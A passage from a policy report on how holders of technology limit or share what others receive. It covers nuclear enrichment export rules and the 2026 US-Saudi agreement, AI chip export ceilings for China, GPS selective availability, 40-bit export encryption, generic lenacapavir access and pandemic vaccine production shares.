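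Sharing reactors carried a smaller risk, at least where inspectors had access. The Congressional Research Service wrote in 2014 that no country that was in good standing with the IAEA and had all its nuclear material under inspection had used declared facilities to make material for weapons. CIRUS had no such inspections. This record supports sharing reactors under inspection more strongly than it supports any particular rule on enrichment, since few suppliers have been willing to test one.

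Suppliers could also have done more to protect customers from being cut off while still withholding the technology. One model is Russia's International Uranium Enrichment Centre at Angarsk, which opened in 2007. Kazakhstan, Ukraine and Armenia joined it and share its profits. They have no access to the enrichment process and promise not to enrich uranium on their own soil. The arrangement gives the partners a stake in the plant, but Russia could still refuse to supply them.

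### Supplier rules up to 2026

The 1975 London meetings produced voluntary export guidelines and grew into the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In 2011 its members agreed on new rules for enrichment, set out in IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Netherlands* (2011). A recipient must belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, comply with its inspection agreement and meet security and export control standards. Suppliers should ask the recipient not to enrich above 20%, and should build the plant to make enrichment above that level as difficult as practicable.

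Even when a country is eligible for a plant that uses an established enrichment method, suppliers should avoid sharing design and manufacturing knowledge, and should transfer equipment only under conditions that prevent copying. People in the industry call a plant supplied this way a "black box", because the customer receives the output without learning how the machines work. Partners in a joint enterprise such as Urenco can still share this knowledge among themselves.

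The rule against copying explicitly withholds what a recipient would need to carry on alone. There is a good reason for this, since a country that can copy a plant might build another in secret. But the recipient of a black-box plant depends on the supplier for repairs and replacement machines, even if the plant is on its own territory. The 20% limit by itself gives less protection than it seems to, because enriching uranium to that level takes about nine-tenths of the work needed to reach weapons grade.

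Kerr and Nikitin (2026) explain in *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries* that American law requires recipients to get American consent before they enrich material supplied by the United States or produced with its technology. The law does not require them to give up enrichment, but in 2009 the United Arab Emirates agreed to forgo both enrichment and reprocessing. An American official called this "the gold standard", and the United States has since tried to persuade some other countries to accept similar terms.

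Saudi Arabia would not promise to forgo enrichment and reprocessing. Longstanding American policy had made nuclear cooperation with the kingdom conditional on that promise and on stricter inspections, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). But the agreement the two governments signed in July 2026 includes neither condition. Cyprus Mail's *US says it reaches nuclear power deal with Saudi Arabia* (2026) reported that the agreement would allow American AP1000 reactors, enrichment and reprocessing. It omits the Additional Protocol, which gives IAEA inspectors wider access and is normally expected under the 2011 supplier rules before any transfer of enrichment technology.

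Saudi Arabia had long said that it could turn to China or Russia instead of the United States. The Trump administration used this point in a report to Congress, quoted in PBS's *Proposed Saudi-U.S. deal could allow uranium enrichment*, and argued that competitors had exploited earlier American indecision to disadvantage American industry. As in 1971, a holder of the technology became more flexible about enrichment when it risked losing customers and influence by refusing.

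The United States was also at war with Iran, in part to destroy its ability to develop a nuclear weapon. Saudi Arabia's crown prince has said that the kingdom would build a bomb if Iran did. A supplier worried only about danger should have demanded especially strict inspections from such a customer. Before the signing, Alexander Bollfrass of the International Institute for Strategic Studies told the Associated Press that the United States was willing, at least in theory, to transfer highly sensitive technology without as much oversight as one would expect.

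The administration could reply that an American-run plant would be safer than one that Saudi Arabia built with another partner. The agreement first requires a two-year study of whether enrichment in the kingdom would be commercially viable. If the study finds that it would be, one option is for the United States to build and operate the plant, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal*. Nuclear Engineering International's *US greenlights Saudi nuclear deal* describes an expected black-box arrangement in which an American consortium would own, guard and manage the centrifuges. Saudi Arabia would host the plant without gaining the knowledge to run or copy it.

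A black box does not remove all of the danger, because a government could seize the plant or learn from it over time. AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) points out that the bilateral inspection arrangement would cover only facilities under the agreement, not others that Saudi Arabia might build later. In early December, AGSI expected the agreement to take effect that month. President Trump had insisted that cooperation would go ahead only if Saudi Arabia joined the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states established relations with Israel, but the agreement contains no such condition. According to an administration memo seen by NPR, the agreement provides a legal route for cooperation on enrichment but does not oblige the United States to transfer any of the technology.

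## Export rules that keep chips, satellite positioning and encryption a step behind

The US government published limits on the AI chips, satellite positioning and encryption that foreigners could have, measured in operations per second, metres of error and bits in a key. The limits show that it meant to supply less than the best, although its reasons are still open to dispute. For uranium enrichment, historians had to piece together American motives from memos that stayed secret for decades.

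These cases involve sales and open services more than gifts. Chinese companies pay for chips, foreign customers paid for encryption software, and anyone with a receiver can use satellite signals for free. The holder therefore gains mostly revenue and market share from supplying them, and little gratitude.

Export limits have sometimes risen. One explanation is that a holder permits a better version once recipients can get something as good from a rival, as when the United States offered diffusion technology in 1971. A higher limit alone is weak evidence for this, because almost every product improves with time. A fairer test is whether the permitted version moves closer to the holder's best, and whether this happens after a rival has caught up.

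### AI chips for China

Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the chips that developers use to train and run AI models. Until 2022 it sold its best chips in China as soon as they came out, and Chinese cloud companies were among the first customers for its A100 in 2020. The delivery lag was close to zero without export controls, so nearly all of the lag since then has been deliberate.

In October 2022 the Biden administration began requiring licences for chips that exceeded both a threshold for computing speed and one for the speed of the links between chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which calculated as fast as the A100 and H100 but had slower links. The H800's links ran at 400 gigabytes per second, compared with 900 for the H100. A year later the government dropped the link threshold, so the A800 and H800 needed licences too. Nvidia then designed the H20, with far less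 computing speed, to fit under the new limit.

The speeds below are Nvidia's published figures for 16-bit arithmetic, in trillions of operations per second.

| Period | Best chip China could buy | Speed | Nvidia's best chip on sale | Speed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2022 | A800 | 312 | H100 | 989 | 32% |
| Mid-2023 | H800 | 989 | H100 | 989 | 100% |
| Early 2024 | H20 | 148 | H100 | 989 | 15% |
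| August 2025 | H20 | 148 | B200 | 2,250 | 7% |
| January 2026 | H200 | 989 | B300 | 2,250 | 44% |
| December 2026 | H200 | 989 | Rubin | about 4,000 | 25% |

Computing speed matters most for training a model. When a trained model writes an answer, the bottleneck is often how fast the chip can read its memory. The H20 was hardly behind the H100 for that job, since it reads memory at 4.0 terabytes per second, compared with the H100's 3.35. The H800 also remained in use. More than a year after the United States stopped its sale, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 2,048 of them.

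Officials said openly that they wanted a gap. In September 2022 the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and that the United States needed "as large of a lead as possible". The Trump administration disagreed about how large the gap should be. It halted H20 exports in April 2025 and reversed the decision three months later, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CNBC that China was getting America's fourth-best chip, and that he wanted such sales to keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology.

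In December 2025, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking 25% of the proceeds. Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026) put the H200 roughly 18 months behind Nvidia's best chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses exports for the Commerce Department, issued the formal rule in January, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The bureau had presumed that it would refuse applications to export such chips to China, but now agreed to consider them case by case.

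To qualify, a chip needs a "total processing performance" below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The first figure is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. For Nvidia's H200 that is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. AMD's MI325X comes to about 20,900, just under the limit, and Nvidia's B200 comes to 36,000. The Bureau of Industry and Security named the H200 and the MI325X as examples, and officials seem to have set the limit to fit those two products.

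The same policy contains every reason for holding back that this report distinguishes. The bureau wrote of the need to maintain American "technological superiority", which concerns the country's position relative to others. Other conditions, listed in Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China despite $2.4 billion in sales?* (2026), protect the holder's own use. Exports may not take manufacturing capacity away from American customers, and shipments to China may not exceed half the quantity sold for use in the United States. Buyers must also screen their own customers to guard against military use.

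The wish to stay ahead seems to have decided which chips stayed off the list. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised companies in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates to buy tens of thousands of Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200 and B300. If the United States had been short of chips for itself, it would have refused these buyers too. Fear of misuse could still explain the difference, because the United States worries about the Chinese military in particular. But Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026) records that at the hearing on 3 December 2026 the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, described a race with one winner and spoke of preserving American "dominance". In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Nvidia's chief executive told the committee that America should always get the most advanced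 chips first, and more of them than any other country.

### What reached China by December 2026

As of late 2026, American rules allow vetted Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H20 and H200 chips but not its Blackwell or newer Rubin chips, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. The H200 was one generation behind when Trump approved it and is now two behind, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. The gap grew without any change in the permission, because a limit fixed in operations per second falls further behind with every new product until someone raises it.

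Deliveries also lagged behind approvals. Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026) reports that the US government approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. Yet in July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" of Nvidia's H200 chips so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

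Much of this further delay came from China rather than from the holder of the technology. By May, ten Chinese companies had American permission to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, but they held back after guidance from their government, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. Beijing wanted to build up its own chip industry and reportedly feared hidden vulnerabilities in chips that had to pass through American territory. Some H200s arrived in August under Chinese import licences, but domestic chips had taken over the market by then, James (2026) writes in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. About 600,000 more H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland.

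On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company was no longer shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China, but gave no reason. Congress was investigating chip smuggling at the time. The sales were worth $2.4 billion in the latest quarter, about 2% of revenue according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. As of December 2026, Chinese companies may still legally buy the H200 with a licence, but Nvidia is not shipping any.

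The generation gap is smaller in practice than under the licence rules. Chinese developers have rented advanced chips in data centres in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, and a study cited by The Indian Express found numerical patterns in Chinese AI models that suggest they were trained on banned Blackwell hardware. On 16 November the administration issued an interim rule against this kind of remote access.

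### Whether rivals raised the chip limit

Progress at Huawei, China's main chip designer, gives some support to the rival-supply explanation. Outside estimates put its Ascend 910C at nearly 800 trillion 16-bit operations per second by 2025, about five times as many as the H20. Limiting sales to the H20 therefore no longer kept Chinese buyers at that level. Huang had argued for months that shutting American companies out of China would only help their Chinese competitors, and Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that Huawei's progress had influenced the decision on the H200. The United States continued to withhold Blackwell, which no Chinese chip could match.

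Huawei could not make many of these chips, however. Kessler had told Congress in June 2025 that it would produce at most 200,000 advanced AI chips that year, and Washington later approved more than four times that number of American chips in six months. A rival that matches the product but not the quantity leaves the holder with a good deal of leverage. Lutnick had also linked the H20's return to a deal over Chinese rare-earth magnets, and the 25% share gave the government a direct reason to approve sales. The government's gain from selling rose as its loss fell, so it is impossible to tell from this case which mattered more.

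Earlier changes were the opposite of what the theory predicts. In August 2023 Huawei released a phone with a surprisingly advanced Chinese-made processor, and two months later the United States tightened its export limits. A holder that sees evidence of a rival catching up may tighten its controls if it thinks it can still slow the rival down. The 2022 and 2023 rules also restricted the machines that China needed to make its own chips.

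### The blurred GPS signal

The Global Positioning System (GPS) is a set of American military satellites that broadcast the time and their own positions. A receiver calculates its distance from each satellite by multiplying the signal's travel time by the speed of light, and with four satellites it can solve for its position and correct its own clock. Light travels about 30 centimetres in a billionth of a second, so an error of 100 billionths of a second in one satellite's clock makes the calculated distance to that satellite wrong by about 30 metres.

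The US military planned GPS with a precise signal for itself and a rough one for everyone else, but the rough signal worked much better in tests than its designers had expected. From 1990 the Defense Department therefore deliberately degraded it, under a policy called "selective availability". The satellites added small, constantly changing errors to their clock signals, and military receivers had keys that let them remove the errors. The government promised civilians a horizontal accuracy of 100 metres, 95% of the time.

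American civilians got the same poor signal as foreigners, because the satellites broadcast one civilian signal to everyone. Many American soldiers also got it at first, because the army went into the 1990–91 Gulf War short of military receivers and bought thousands of civilian ones. The Defense Department needed those receivers to be accurate, so it switched off the deliberate errors in the civilian signal until the war was over.

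On the night of 1 May 2000 the United States permanently stopped adding errors to civilian GPS signals. At one fixed station, 95% of the positions calculated in a day had fallen within 45 metres of the true location, and afterwards 95% fell within 6.3 metres. Receivers already in cars and boats became about seven times more accurate, so civilians did not have to buy new ones.

President Clinton justified the change by saying that better accuracy would help emergency services, science and business, and would encourage people around the world to adopt GPS. He also said that the military had shown it could deny the signal in a particular region when national security required it, and had assessed the risk of the change as small. In 1996 he had set a deadline of 2006, so the change came up to six years ahead of it.

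It is less clear that a rival system pushed President Clinton to stop blurring the civilian GPS signal in 2000. Russia's GLONASS satellites broadcast an unblurred civilian signal, but by then the system had lost more than half of its satellites. The European Union had only begun to plan its own system, Galileo. The main competition came from ground stations that corrected the blurred GPS signal. A station at a precisely known location can measure the error in each satellite's signal and broadcast a correction to nearby receivers. The US Coast Guard ran such a service for shipping, with errors of under 10 metres, and an enemy could have built one too. One part of the US government was therefore paying to remove errors that another part had added.

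If workarounds count as rivals, GPS fits the rule well. But regional jamming may have mattered more, because it gave the military a new way to protect its advantage without degrading the signal for everyone. The United States also kept separate encrypted signals that are harder to jam. Foreign users gained accuracy but still depended on a service the Pentagon could deny them, which is partly why Europe went ahead with Galileo.

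### Forty-bit encryption

Encryption software scrambles a message with a secret number called a key. If the method has no flaw, an eavesdropper has to try every possible key, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys. During the Cold War the United States classed encryption as a munition because its intelligence agencies wanted to keep reading foreign communications. In 1992 the software industry arranged with one of those agencies, the National Security Agency, for quick export approval of certain products with keys of no more than 40 bits. Web browsers later came in two editions, with 128-bit keys for Americans and 40-bit keys for the rest of the world.

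A 40-bit key has

2⁴⁰ ≈ 1.1 trillion

possible values. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, used 250 ordinary workstations to test about 100 billion keys an hour. At that rate the whole search takes 11 hours, and he found the key to a public challenge message in three and a half. A 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many values and would have kept the same machines busy for up to 82 years. A 128-bit key would have taken them about 4 × 10²³ years. The legal export version was therefore useful against a nosy neighbour and nearly worthless against a government.

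The limit on key length rose in steps. From the start of 1997, companies could export 56-bit products if they promised to add a way for the authorities to recover keys. In 1998 the government dropped that condition, and in January 2000 it allowed exports of mass-market software with keys of any length after a one-time review, except to a few countries it accused of supporting terrorism.

By then foreigners had plenty of alternatives. A 1999 George Washington University survey found 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, at least 167 of which used strong methods. American companies complained that they were losing sales to sellers who faced no such limit. Civil-liberties groups were also fighting the controls in court, and that year a federal appeals panel held that they violated free speech, although the court later withdrew the ruling to rehear the case. The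 White House presented the new policy as a balance between commerce, privacy and security, and asked Congress for $80 million to help the FBI cope with encrypted evidence. As with GPS, officials gave up a blunt restriction but looked for another way to keep some of its benefits.

Encryption is the best fit of the three, but the export limit rose slowly. A Swiss-designed cipher with 128-bit keys had been public since 1991, and an Australian programmer released free software for encrypting web traffic in 1995. One reason for the delay may be that most people use whatever encryption comes with their browser. As long as they did, the NSA could read a lot of traffic even though people could download better products. A holder's advantage depends on whether recipients actually switch to the alternative.

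The weak version remained in use after the rule ended because programmers had written it into the standard methods by which a browser and a website agree on a key, and many never removed it. In March 2015 researchers disclosed an attack called FREAK. Someone sitting between a browser and a website could change the opening message to ask for an export-grade key, and some browsers accepted the key even though they had not requested it. A second export limit had capped these keys, which used the RSA method, at 512 bits. Breaking one required factoring a large number, which by 2015 took about seven hours and $100 of rented computing. More than a third of encrypted websites were open to the attack at first, including the NSA's public site.

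Two similar attacks followed. Logjam, in May 2015, exploited the export version of another key-exchange method and affected about 8% of the million most popular websites. DROWN, in 2016, used an obsolete protocol with 40-bit export keys to break into modern connections, and a third of encrypted web servers were vulnerable. Americans were as exposed as anyone else. Two versions of a communication standard have to work together, so the holder's own citizens can end up with the version it made for foreigners. Chips are different, because old ones do not make new ones less secure.

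### How old exported technology is without any rule

Technology moves abroad late even when nobody forbids it. In *International Investment and International Trade in the Product Cycle* (1966), the economist Raymond Vernon explained why American companies made new products at home first. The United States had many rich customers and expensive labour, so it was the first market for products such as washing machines. While the design was still changing, manufacturers wanted to be near their customers and suppliers and cared less about cost. Once the design settled, they could look for somewhere cheaper to produce.

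Vernon argued that a company would go on exporting while

marginal cost at home + transport < average cost of producing abroad.

The left side is the cost of making one more unit in an existing factory, and the right side includes the cost of a new factory. As foreign demand grows, a new plant can spread its fixed costs over more units, and eventually production moves abroad. He added that companies often moved when a competitor threatened their export market. This is the rival-supply rule in a purely commercial form, and no one in this account wants the foreign buyer to be behind.

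In *Technology Transfer to Overseas Subsidiaries by U.S.-Based Firms* (1980), Mansfield and Romeo measured the time between the first use of 65 technologies in the United States and their transfer abroad by American companies. The average was 5.8 years for subsidiaries in developed countries, 9.8 years for subsidiaries in developing countries, and 13.1 years for licences and joint ventures, where the recipient was partly or wholly independent. Companies evidently sent newer technology to recipients they controlled. The sample is small and old, and companies may have licensed out their least valuable technologies, but a delay of several years was clearly normal.

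These are the ages of production methods, so they don't help in judging the delay for the H200, a finished product that would have reached China at once without the controls. They are more useful for judging Taiwan's rules, which limit the processes that chip manufacturers, mainly Nvidia's supplier TSMC, may use in their plants abroad. Officials long described the requirement as "N−1", meaning that a foreign plant must be at least one generation behind the newest process in Taiwan, but since late 2025 they have spoken of "N−2", or two generations. They want to keep the most advanced work at home, and many Taiwanese believe that the world's dependence on their factories helps protect the island from China.

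Taiwan's limit on the chipmaking processes that can be used abroad rises automatically, unlike the American ceiling on chips. Each new process at home allows an older one to be used abroad, so the permitted technology improves while the gap stays the same. Taiwanese officials have moved toward a wider gap despite foreign competition. Samsung began making what it calls 3-nanometre chips in South Korea in 2022, before TSMC did, and Intel has since started production of a competing process in Arizona. A country that values others' dependence on it for its own safety has more than sales to consider when setting such a limit.

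The rule may not have delayed much so far. Evertiq's *TSMC targets 3nm production at second Japan fab by 2028* (2026) reports that TSMC now plans to make 3-nanometre chips at its second Japanese plant in 2028. TSMC began making them in Taiwan at the end of 2022, so the process will be between five and six years old, very close to the average age Mansfield and Romeo found for technology transferred to subsidiaries in developed countries. TSMC had earlier planned to use much older processes in Japan, though neither version of the rule required this. Evertiq attributes the change to demand for advanced chips.

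Arizona will be a harder test of the N−2 rule. TSMC's first plant there began making 4-nanometre chips in late 2024, one generation behind Taiwan, and the company wants to make 2-nanometre chips in Arizona before 2030. Whether the rule would delay that depends on how officials count A16, a process TSMC places between its 2-nanometre generation and the next.

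## What has led holders to share earlier or newer things

Some recipients have received the newest version of a technology while the holder was still using it, or before the holder had used it. Foreign utilities ran two new reactor designs before the supplier's own country did, and the United States ended its deliberate GPS errors for everyone on the same night. The holder lost little in either case, and the foreign utilities paid for their reactors. The HIV drug lenacapavir is better documented, because the manufacturer and the funders published most of the dates and quantities as they went along.

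### Lenacapavir's first year

Lenacapavir is an injection that protects against HIV for six months. In one of two large trials, nobody who received it became infected, and in the other it cut the risk by 96%. The US Food and Drug Administration approved it for prevention on 18 June 2025. On 18 November its American developer, Gilead (2025), announced that the first shipments had reached Eswatini and Zambia.

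Lenacapavir's delivery lag was five months, whereas the previous long-acting injection, cabotegravir, took about two years to get from American approval to a public programme in Zambia. The five months included steps that no holder could have skipped. Zambia had to give its own approval, and Eswatini's health ministry relied on foreign approval and WHO prequalification before it authorised imports. Very little of the lag looks deliberate, and the recipients got the same product as Americans.

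The first shipments contained roughly 500 doses per country, enough to protect 500 people for six months, according to Graphic Online's *First doses of HIV prevention drug lenacapavir delivered to Zambia, Eswatini*. By April 2026, about 135,000 doses had reached nine African countries, according to Health Policy Watch's *One Million More People to Get HIV ‘Miracle’ Drug Lenacapavir*. That would protect about 67,500 people for a year, while the funders hoped to reach three million by the end of 2028. A holder can make its delivery lag look very short by sending a very small first shipment, so the date of that shipment should be reported with its quantity.

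### Who paid, and when they promised to

Gilead and its funders made their main commitments before anyone knew whether regulators would approve lenacapavir. Gilead's *Accelerating Global Access to Lenacapavir* reports that the company first invested in extra manufacturing capacity in 2024. That December, the US government and the Global Fund, which finances programmes against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, announced a plan to reach two million people once the drug was approved. CSIS's *The Lenacapavir Partnership and the Evolution of U.S. Foreign Assistance* describes the purchase agreement that followed as an advance market commitment, a promise to buy that a manufacturer can rely on when deciding how much to make.

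The Global Fund and the United States paid for the African doses. The fund's *Global Fund Secures Access to Breakthrough HIV Prevention Drug Lenacapavir* (2025) says that private donors, including the Children's Investment Fund Foundation, contributed to its share. Gilead agreed to supply up to two million people at no profit, and in April 2026 the funders and the company raised the number to three million. In the United States, Gilead charged $28,218 per person per year.

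On 2 October 2024, more than eight months before the American approval, the company also signed royalty-free licences allowing six manufacturers in Egypt, India and Pakistan to make generic versions and sell them in 120 countries. Other funders then paid to speed up the generics. The Gates Foundation gave one licensee, Hetero, upfront funding and guaranteed it a volume of sales, according to the O'Neill Institute (2025). Unitaid, an international health agency, and its partners made a similar arrangement with another licensee, Dr. Reddy's, to supply the drug for $40 a year.

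Dr. Reddy's generic lenacapavir, a drug for HIV prevention, reached Zambia on 25 November 2026. The Global Fund's *First Deliveries of Generic Lenacapavir for HIV Prevention Arrive in Countries* (2026) announced that Uganda would receive the generic within days and Zimbabwe early in 2027. It arrived one year after Gilead's own product, although the patents don't start to expire until 2034.

The licences also make recipients less dependent on Gilead. If the company stopped shipping the drug, six other manufacturers would have permission to make it, and at least one already knows how. The licences therefore do much better on the cut-off test than any vaccine donation in 2021. But Gilead can still end a licence if a manufacturer lets the drug reach other markets, and the African countries that use the drug will still import it.

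### Who was left out

The licences exclude 26 middle-income countries. Four of them, Argentina, Brazil, Mexico and Peru, hosted one of the trials, and *Gilead's Voluntary License on Lenacapavir* (2025), from the medical charity Doctors Without Borders (MSF), calls excluding them unethical. MSF adds that ten of the 26 have no lenacapavir patent in force, but that the licences may still stop the generic companies from selling there.

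Gilead has said that it chose countries by their HIV incidence and the resources they had to respond. Its choices are also consistent with wanting to give up only the markets where it expected little revenue, since countries with fewer resources can generally pay less. In October 2026 Peru had neither approved the drug nor received a price for it, according to Infobae's *Perú queda excluido del acuerdo para acceder a genéricos de una inyección* (2026).

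In September 2026 Gilead agreed to let 14 Latin American countries not covered by the licences buy lenacapavir through the Pan American Health Organization. ABC Color's *Gilead y la OPS pactan ampliar el acceso a la PrEP* (2026) reported that the company was also discussing local production with Brazil's health ministry. Activists objected to the secrecy and delay, and Make Medicines Affordable's *A pathway is not access* (2026) demanded more openness about the terms.

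When an outside funder pays for early access, the funder's politics can decide who gets it. South Africa is in the licensed territory but lost American doses during a political dispute between the two governments. An American official said that the United States "will not be contributing doses to South Africa", Health Policy Watch reported in *South Africa may be excluded from future US grants for HIV*. The Global Fund allocated the country 974,450 doses for 2026 and 2027. According to allAfrica, modellers think it needs more than 30 times as many to make a real difference to its 173,000 new infections a year.

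Gilead's licence is unusually generous, but it also protects Gilead's own supply. Licensees may not buy ingredients, or even vials, from a company that supplies Gilead unless that company first confirms in writing that it can meet Gilead's forecast demand for the next 12 months. Gilead could be generous because it gave up little profit in countries that could never have paid American prices, and because strict rules against resale keep the $40 version away from customers who pay $28,218.

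### A share of production agreed in advance

Vaccine donors in 2009 and 2021 mostly decided what to give after seeing how much they needed. An alternative is to sign a contract before a pandemic that promises a percentage of each batch as it leaves the factory.

WHO's member states first tried exchanging virus samples for access to vaccines with influenza. By early 2007 Indonesia had stopped sending H5N1 bird flu samples to WHO's laboratory network, because foreign companies could use them to make vaccines that Indonesians might never get. Manufacturers needed the samples, which gave poorer countries something to bargain with. The dispute led to the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework of 2011.

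Under the framework, a vaccine manufacturer that wants samples from the network signs a supply agreement with WHO and chooses at least two of six commitments. It can donate at least 10% of its pandemic vaccine as the doses are made, or reserve at least 10% for WHO to buy at an affordable price. Negotiators may set either share anywhere from 5% to 20%. The other options cover antiviral drugs and licences for manufacturers in developing countries. WHO has signed agreements with more than a dozen vaccine makers.

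A manufacturer has good reasons to accept such terms before a pandemic. It can use the samples now, while the doses it promises do not exist yet and no government is demanding them. During a pandemic, it would have to choose between supplying WHO and filling a government's urgent order. But there has been no influenza pandemic since 2011, and the agreements did not apply to COVID-19, so nobody knows whether manufacturers would deliver the doses.

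The WHO Pandemic Agreement, which the World Health Assembly adopted on 20 May 2025, extends the idea to other diseases and to treatments and tests. Its Article 12 calls for each participating manufacturer to provide "rapid access targeting 20%" of its real-time production during a pandemic emergency. The manufacturer must donate at least 10% of its total production, which is half of the target, and reserve the rest of the 20% for WHO at affordable prices. Only the 10% is a firm minimum, because "targeting" does not guarantee the full share. Gazeta News' *Pandemias* (2026) adds that WHO would distribute the products according to risk and need, with particular attention to developing countries.

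None of this is in force. The details are left to an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing, and countries cannot sign the agreement until the Assembly adopts that annex. Negotiators missed their first deadline in May 2026. Their ninth formal meeting ended on 13 November without a final text, and WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) now gives May 2027 as the target. Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* reports that negotiators claimed significant progress and will meet three more times between January and March.

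The open questions affect how many doses the system would produce. *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal*, from Rebel News, a Canadian outlet hostile to the treaty, reports that the definition of a participating manufacturer is still undecided. A company that does not participate owes nothing. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) quotes a draft that leaves open whether to exclude influenza viruses, which the 2011 framework already covers.

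African countries want manufacturers to sign a benefit-sharing contract with WHO before using pathogen samples or data. UA.News' *Anne-Claire Amprou to be considered for WHO group co-chair post* also reports that Indonesia, speaking for a group of countries seeking fairer terms, said they do not want to depend on charity in the next pandemic. These countries have less bargaining power than Indonesia had in 2007, because companies can now design some vaccines from a published genetic sequence without waiting for a sample, as several did for COVID-19.

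### What a production share would change

Suppose a manufacturer makes 100 million doses a month for a year and gives WHO the full 20%. WHO gets 20 million doses a month, at least 10 million of them free, for a total of 240 million over the year. Now suppose a donor sends the same 240 million at 80 million a month, starting in month ten. The running totals, in millions, are as follows.

| End of month | 20% of production | Same total from month ten |
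|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60 | 0 |
| 6 | 120 | 0 |
| 9 | 180 | 0 |
| 10 | 200 | 80 |
| 12 | 240 | 240 |

An annual report would show the same number for both. But the average dose arrives in month 6.5 under the production share and in month 11 under the late donation. One can also count how long each dose is available before the end of the year. If every dose arrives at the end of its month, the production share gives

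20 × (11 + 10 + … + 1 + 0) = 1,320 million dose-months,

and the late donation gives

80 × (2 + 1 + 0) = 240 million.

The early doses are available for five and a half times as long and are easier to use. If the recipients' clinics can administer 40 million doses a month, they can easily keep up with 20 million, but would need until month 15 to finish the late donation.

Under this plan, the manufacturer's other customers wait longer. They receive 80 million doses a month instead of 100 million, so an order of 400 million takes five months to fill rather than four. Over the year they get 960 million doses under either plan. An extra month without vaccine could lead to many deaths in a severe pandemic, and a government will notice those deaths more than the benefit abroad.

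If the percentages had applied in 2021, they would probably have changed the timing of gifts more than the volume. Donated doses made up about 8% of the COVID-19 vaccine doses people received that year, not far below the 10% minimum, but most came late. The full 20% would have been about 1.85 billion doses, roughly twice what COVAX delivered from all sources.

India's export ban showed that a contract with a manufacturer does not bind the government of the country where the factory is. A production share therefore works best if the participating factories are in many countries.

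### Swapping places in the queue

A government that has ordered vaccine for March can swap deliveries with a buyer due to receive the same number of doses in September. It then risks a shortage only between March and September, so its expected loss is smaller than if it gave the doses away.

The swap also saves shelf life, because the doses go straight from the factory to the country that will use them. In the earlier example, a dose with a 26-week shelf life would arrive with 21 weeks left instead of 9 if it skipped the donor's warehouse. The rich buyer's replacement doses are fresh too. A swap through COVAX would also keep the doses within its compensation scheme, avoiding one of the legal problems that held up donations.

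Rich countries readily made similar arrangements among themselves. In July 2021 Israel sent South Korea about 700,000 Pfizer doses that were close to expiry, and South Korea repaid them from its later deliveries. Britain sent Australia four million Pfizer doses on similar terms that September. These loans came from existing stock, so they did not save shelf life in the same way, but they show that governments and a manufacturer could agree on an exchange quickly.

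Swaps that helped poorer countries came later. Late in 2021 the United States postponed some of its Moderna deliveries so that the African Union could buy doses sooner, and Switzerland gave COVAX its place in the queue for a million Moderna doses. COVAX was still only considering "slot-swapping" when Storeng and colleagues described it that autumn. No full count of swaps seems to exist, but the known ones were small compared with donations through COVAX. Rich governments were least willing to give up their places in the queue early in 2021, when those places were worth most.

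The recipient of a swap still has to pay for the doses, as the African Union did for its Moderna doses. A swap can greatly help a country that has money but is far back in the queue, while a country with no money also needs a donor.

### Conditions that recur

Four conditions recur in these cases: advance payment, a share fixed before supplies became scarce, production in several places and rival suppliers. The cases are few, and most are included because the holder did share, so they cannot show how often the same conditions failed to lead to sharing.

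The evidence is strongest for advance payment. Buyers committed money early for lenacapavir, for the Pfizer doses that the United States bought for COVAX, and for the first reactors of a new design, and they got current products each time. COVAX itself, by contrast, lacked the money to sign contracts early. But payment can't be the whole explanation, because India held back doses that COVAX had bought. When production is fixed, paying early only moves a buyer ahead of someone else. It helps everyone only if the money also builds capacity, as the funders of generic lenacapavir intended.

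Fixing a share before supplies run short has the clearest logic of these approaches, though the least direct evidence. The lenacapavir licences support it, because Gilead signed them before it had a product to sell for prevention. However, the Pandemic Agreement's annex is unfinished, and the American government postponed its 2009 pledge within six weeks. Manufacturers' contracts may be harder to abandon than a government's pledge, but no influenza pandemic has tested them yet.

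There is moderate evidence that production in several places helps. It brought generic lenacapavir to Zambia years before the patents expire, while COVAX, which relied on one Indian company, shows the danger of concentrating production. But the six lenacapavir licensees are in only three countries, and no government has yet wanted to keep their output at home. Lenacapavir is also an easy test, because HIV prevention does not cause the sudden worldwide rush for doses that a pandemic does.

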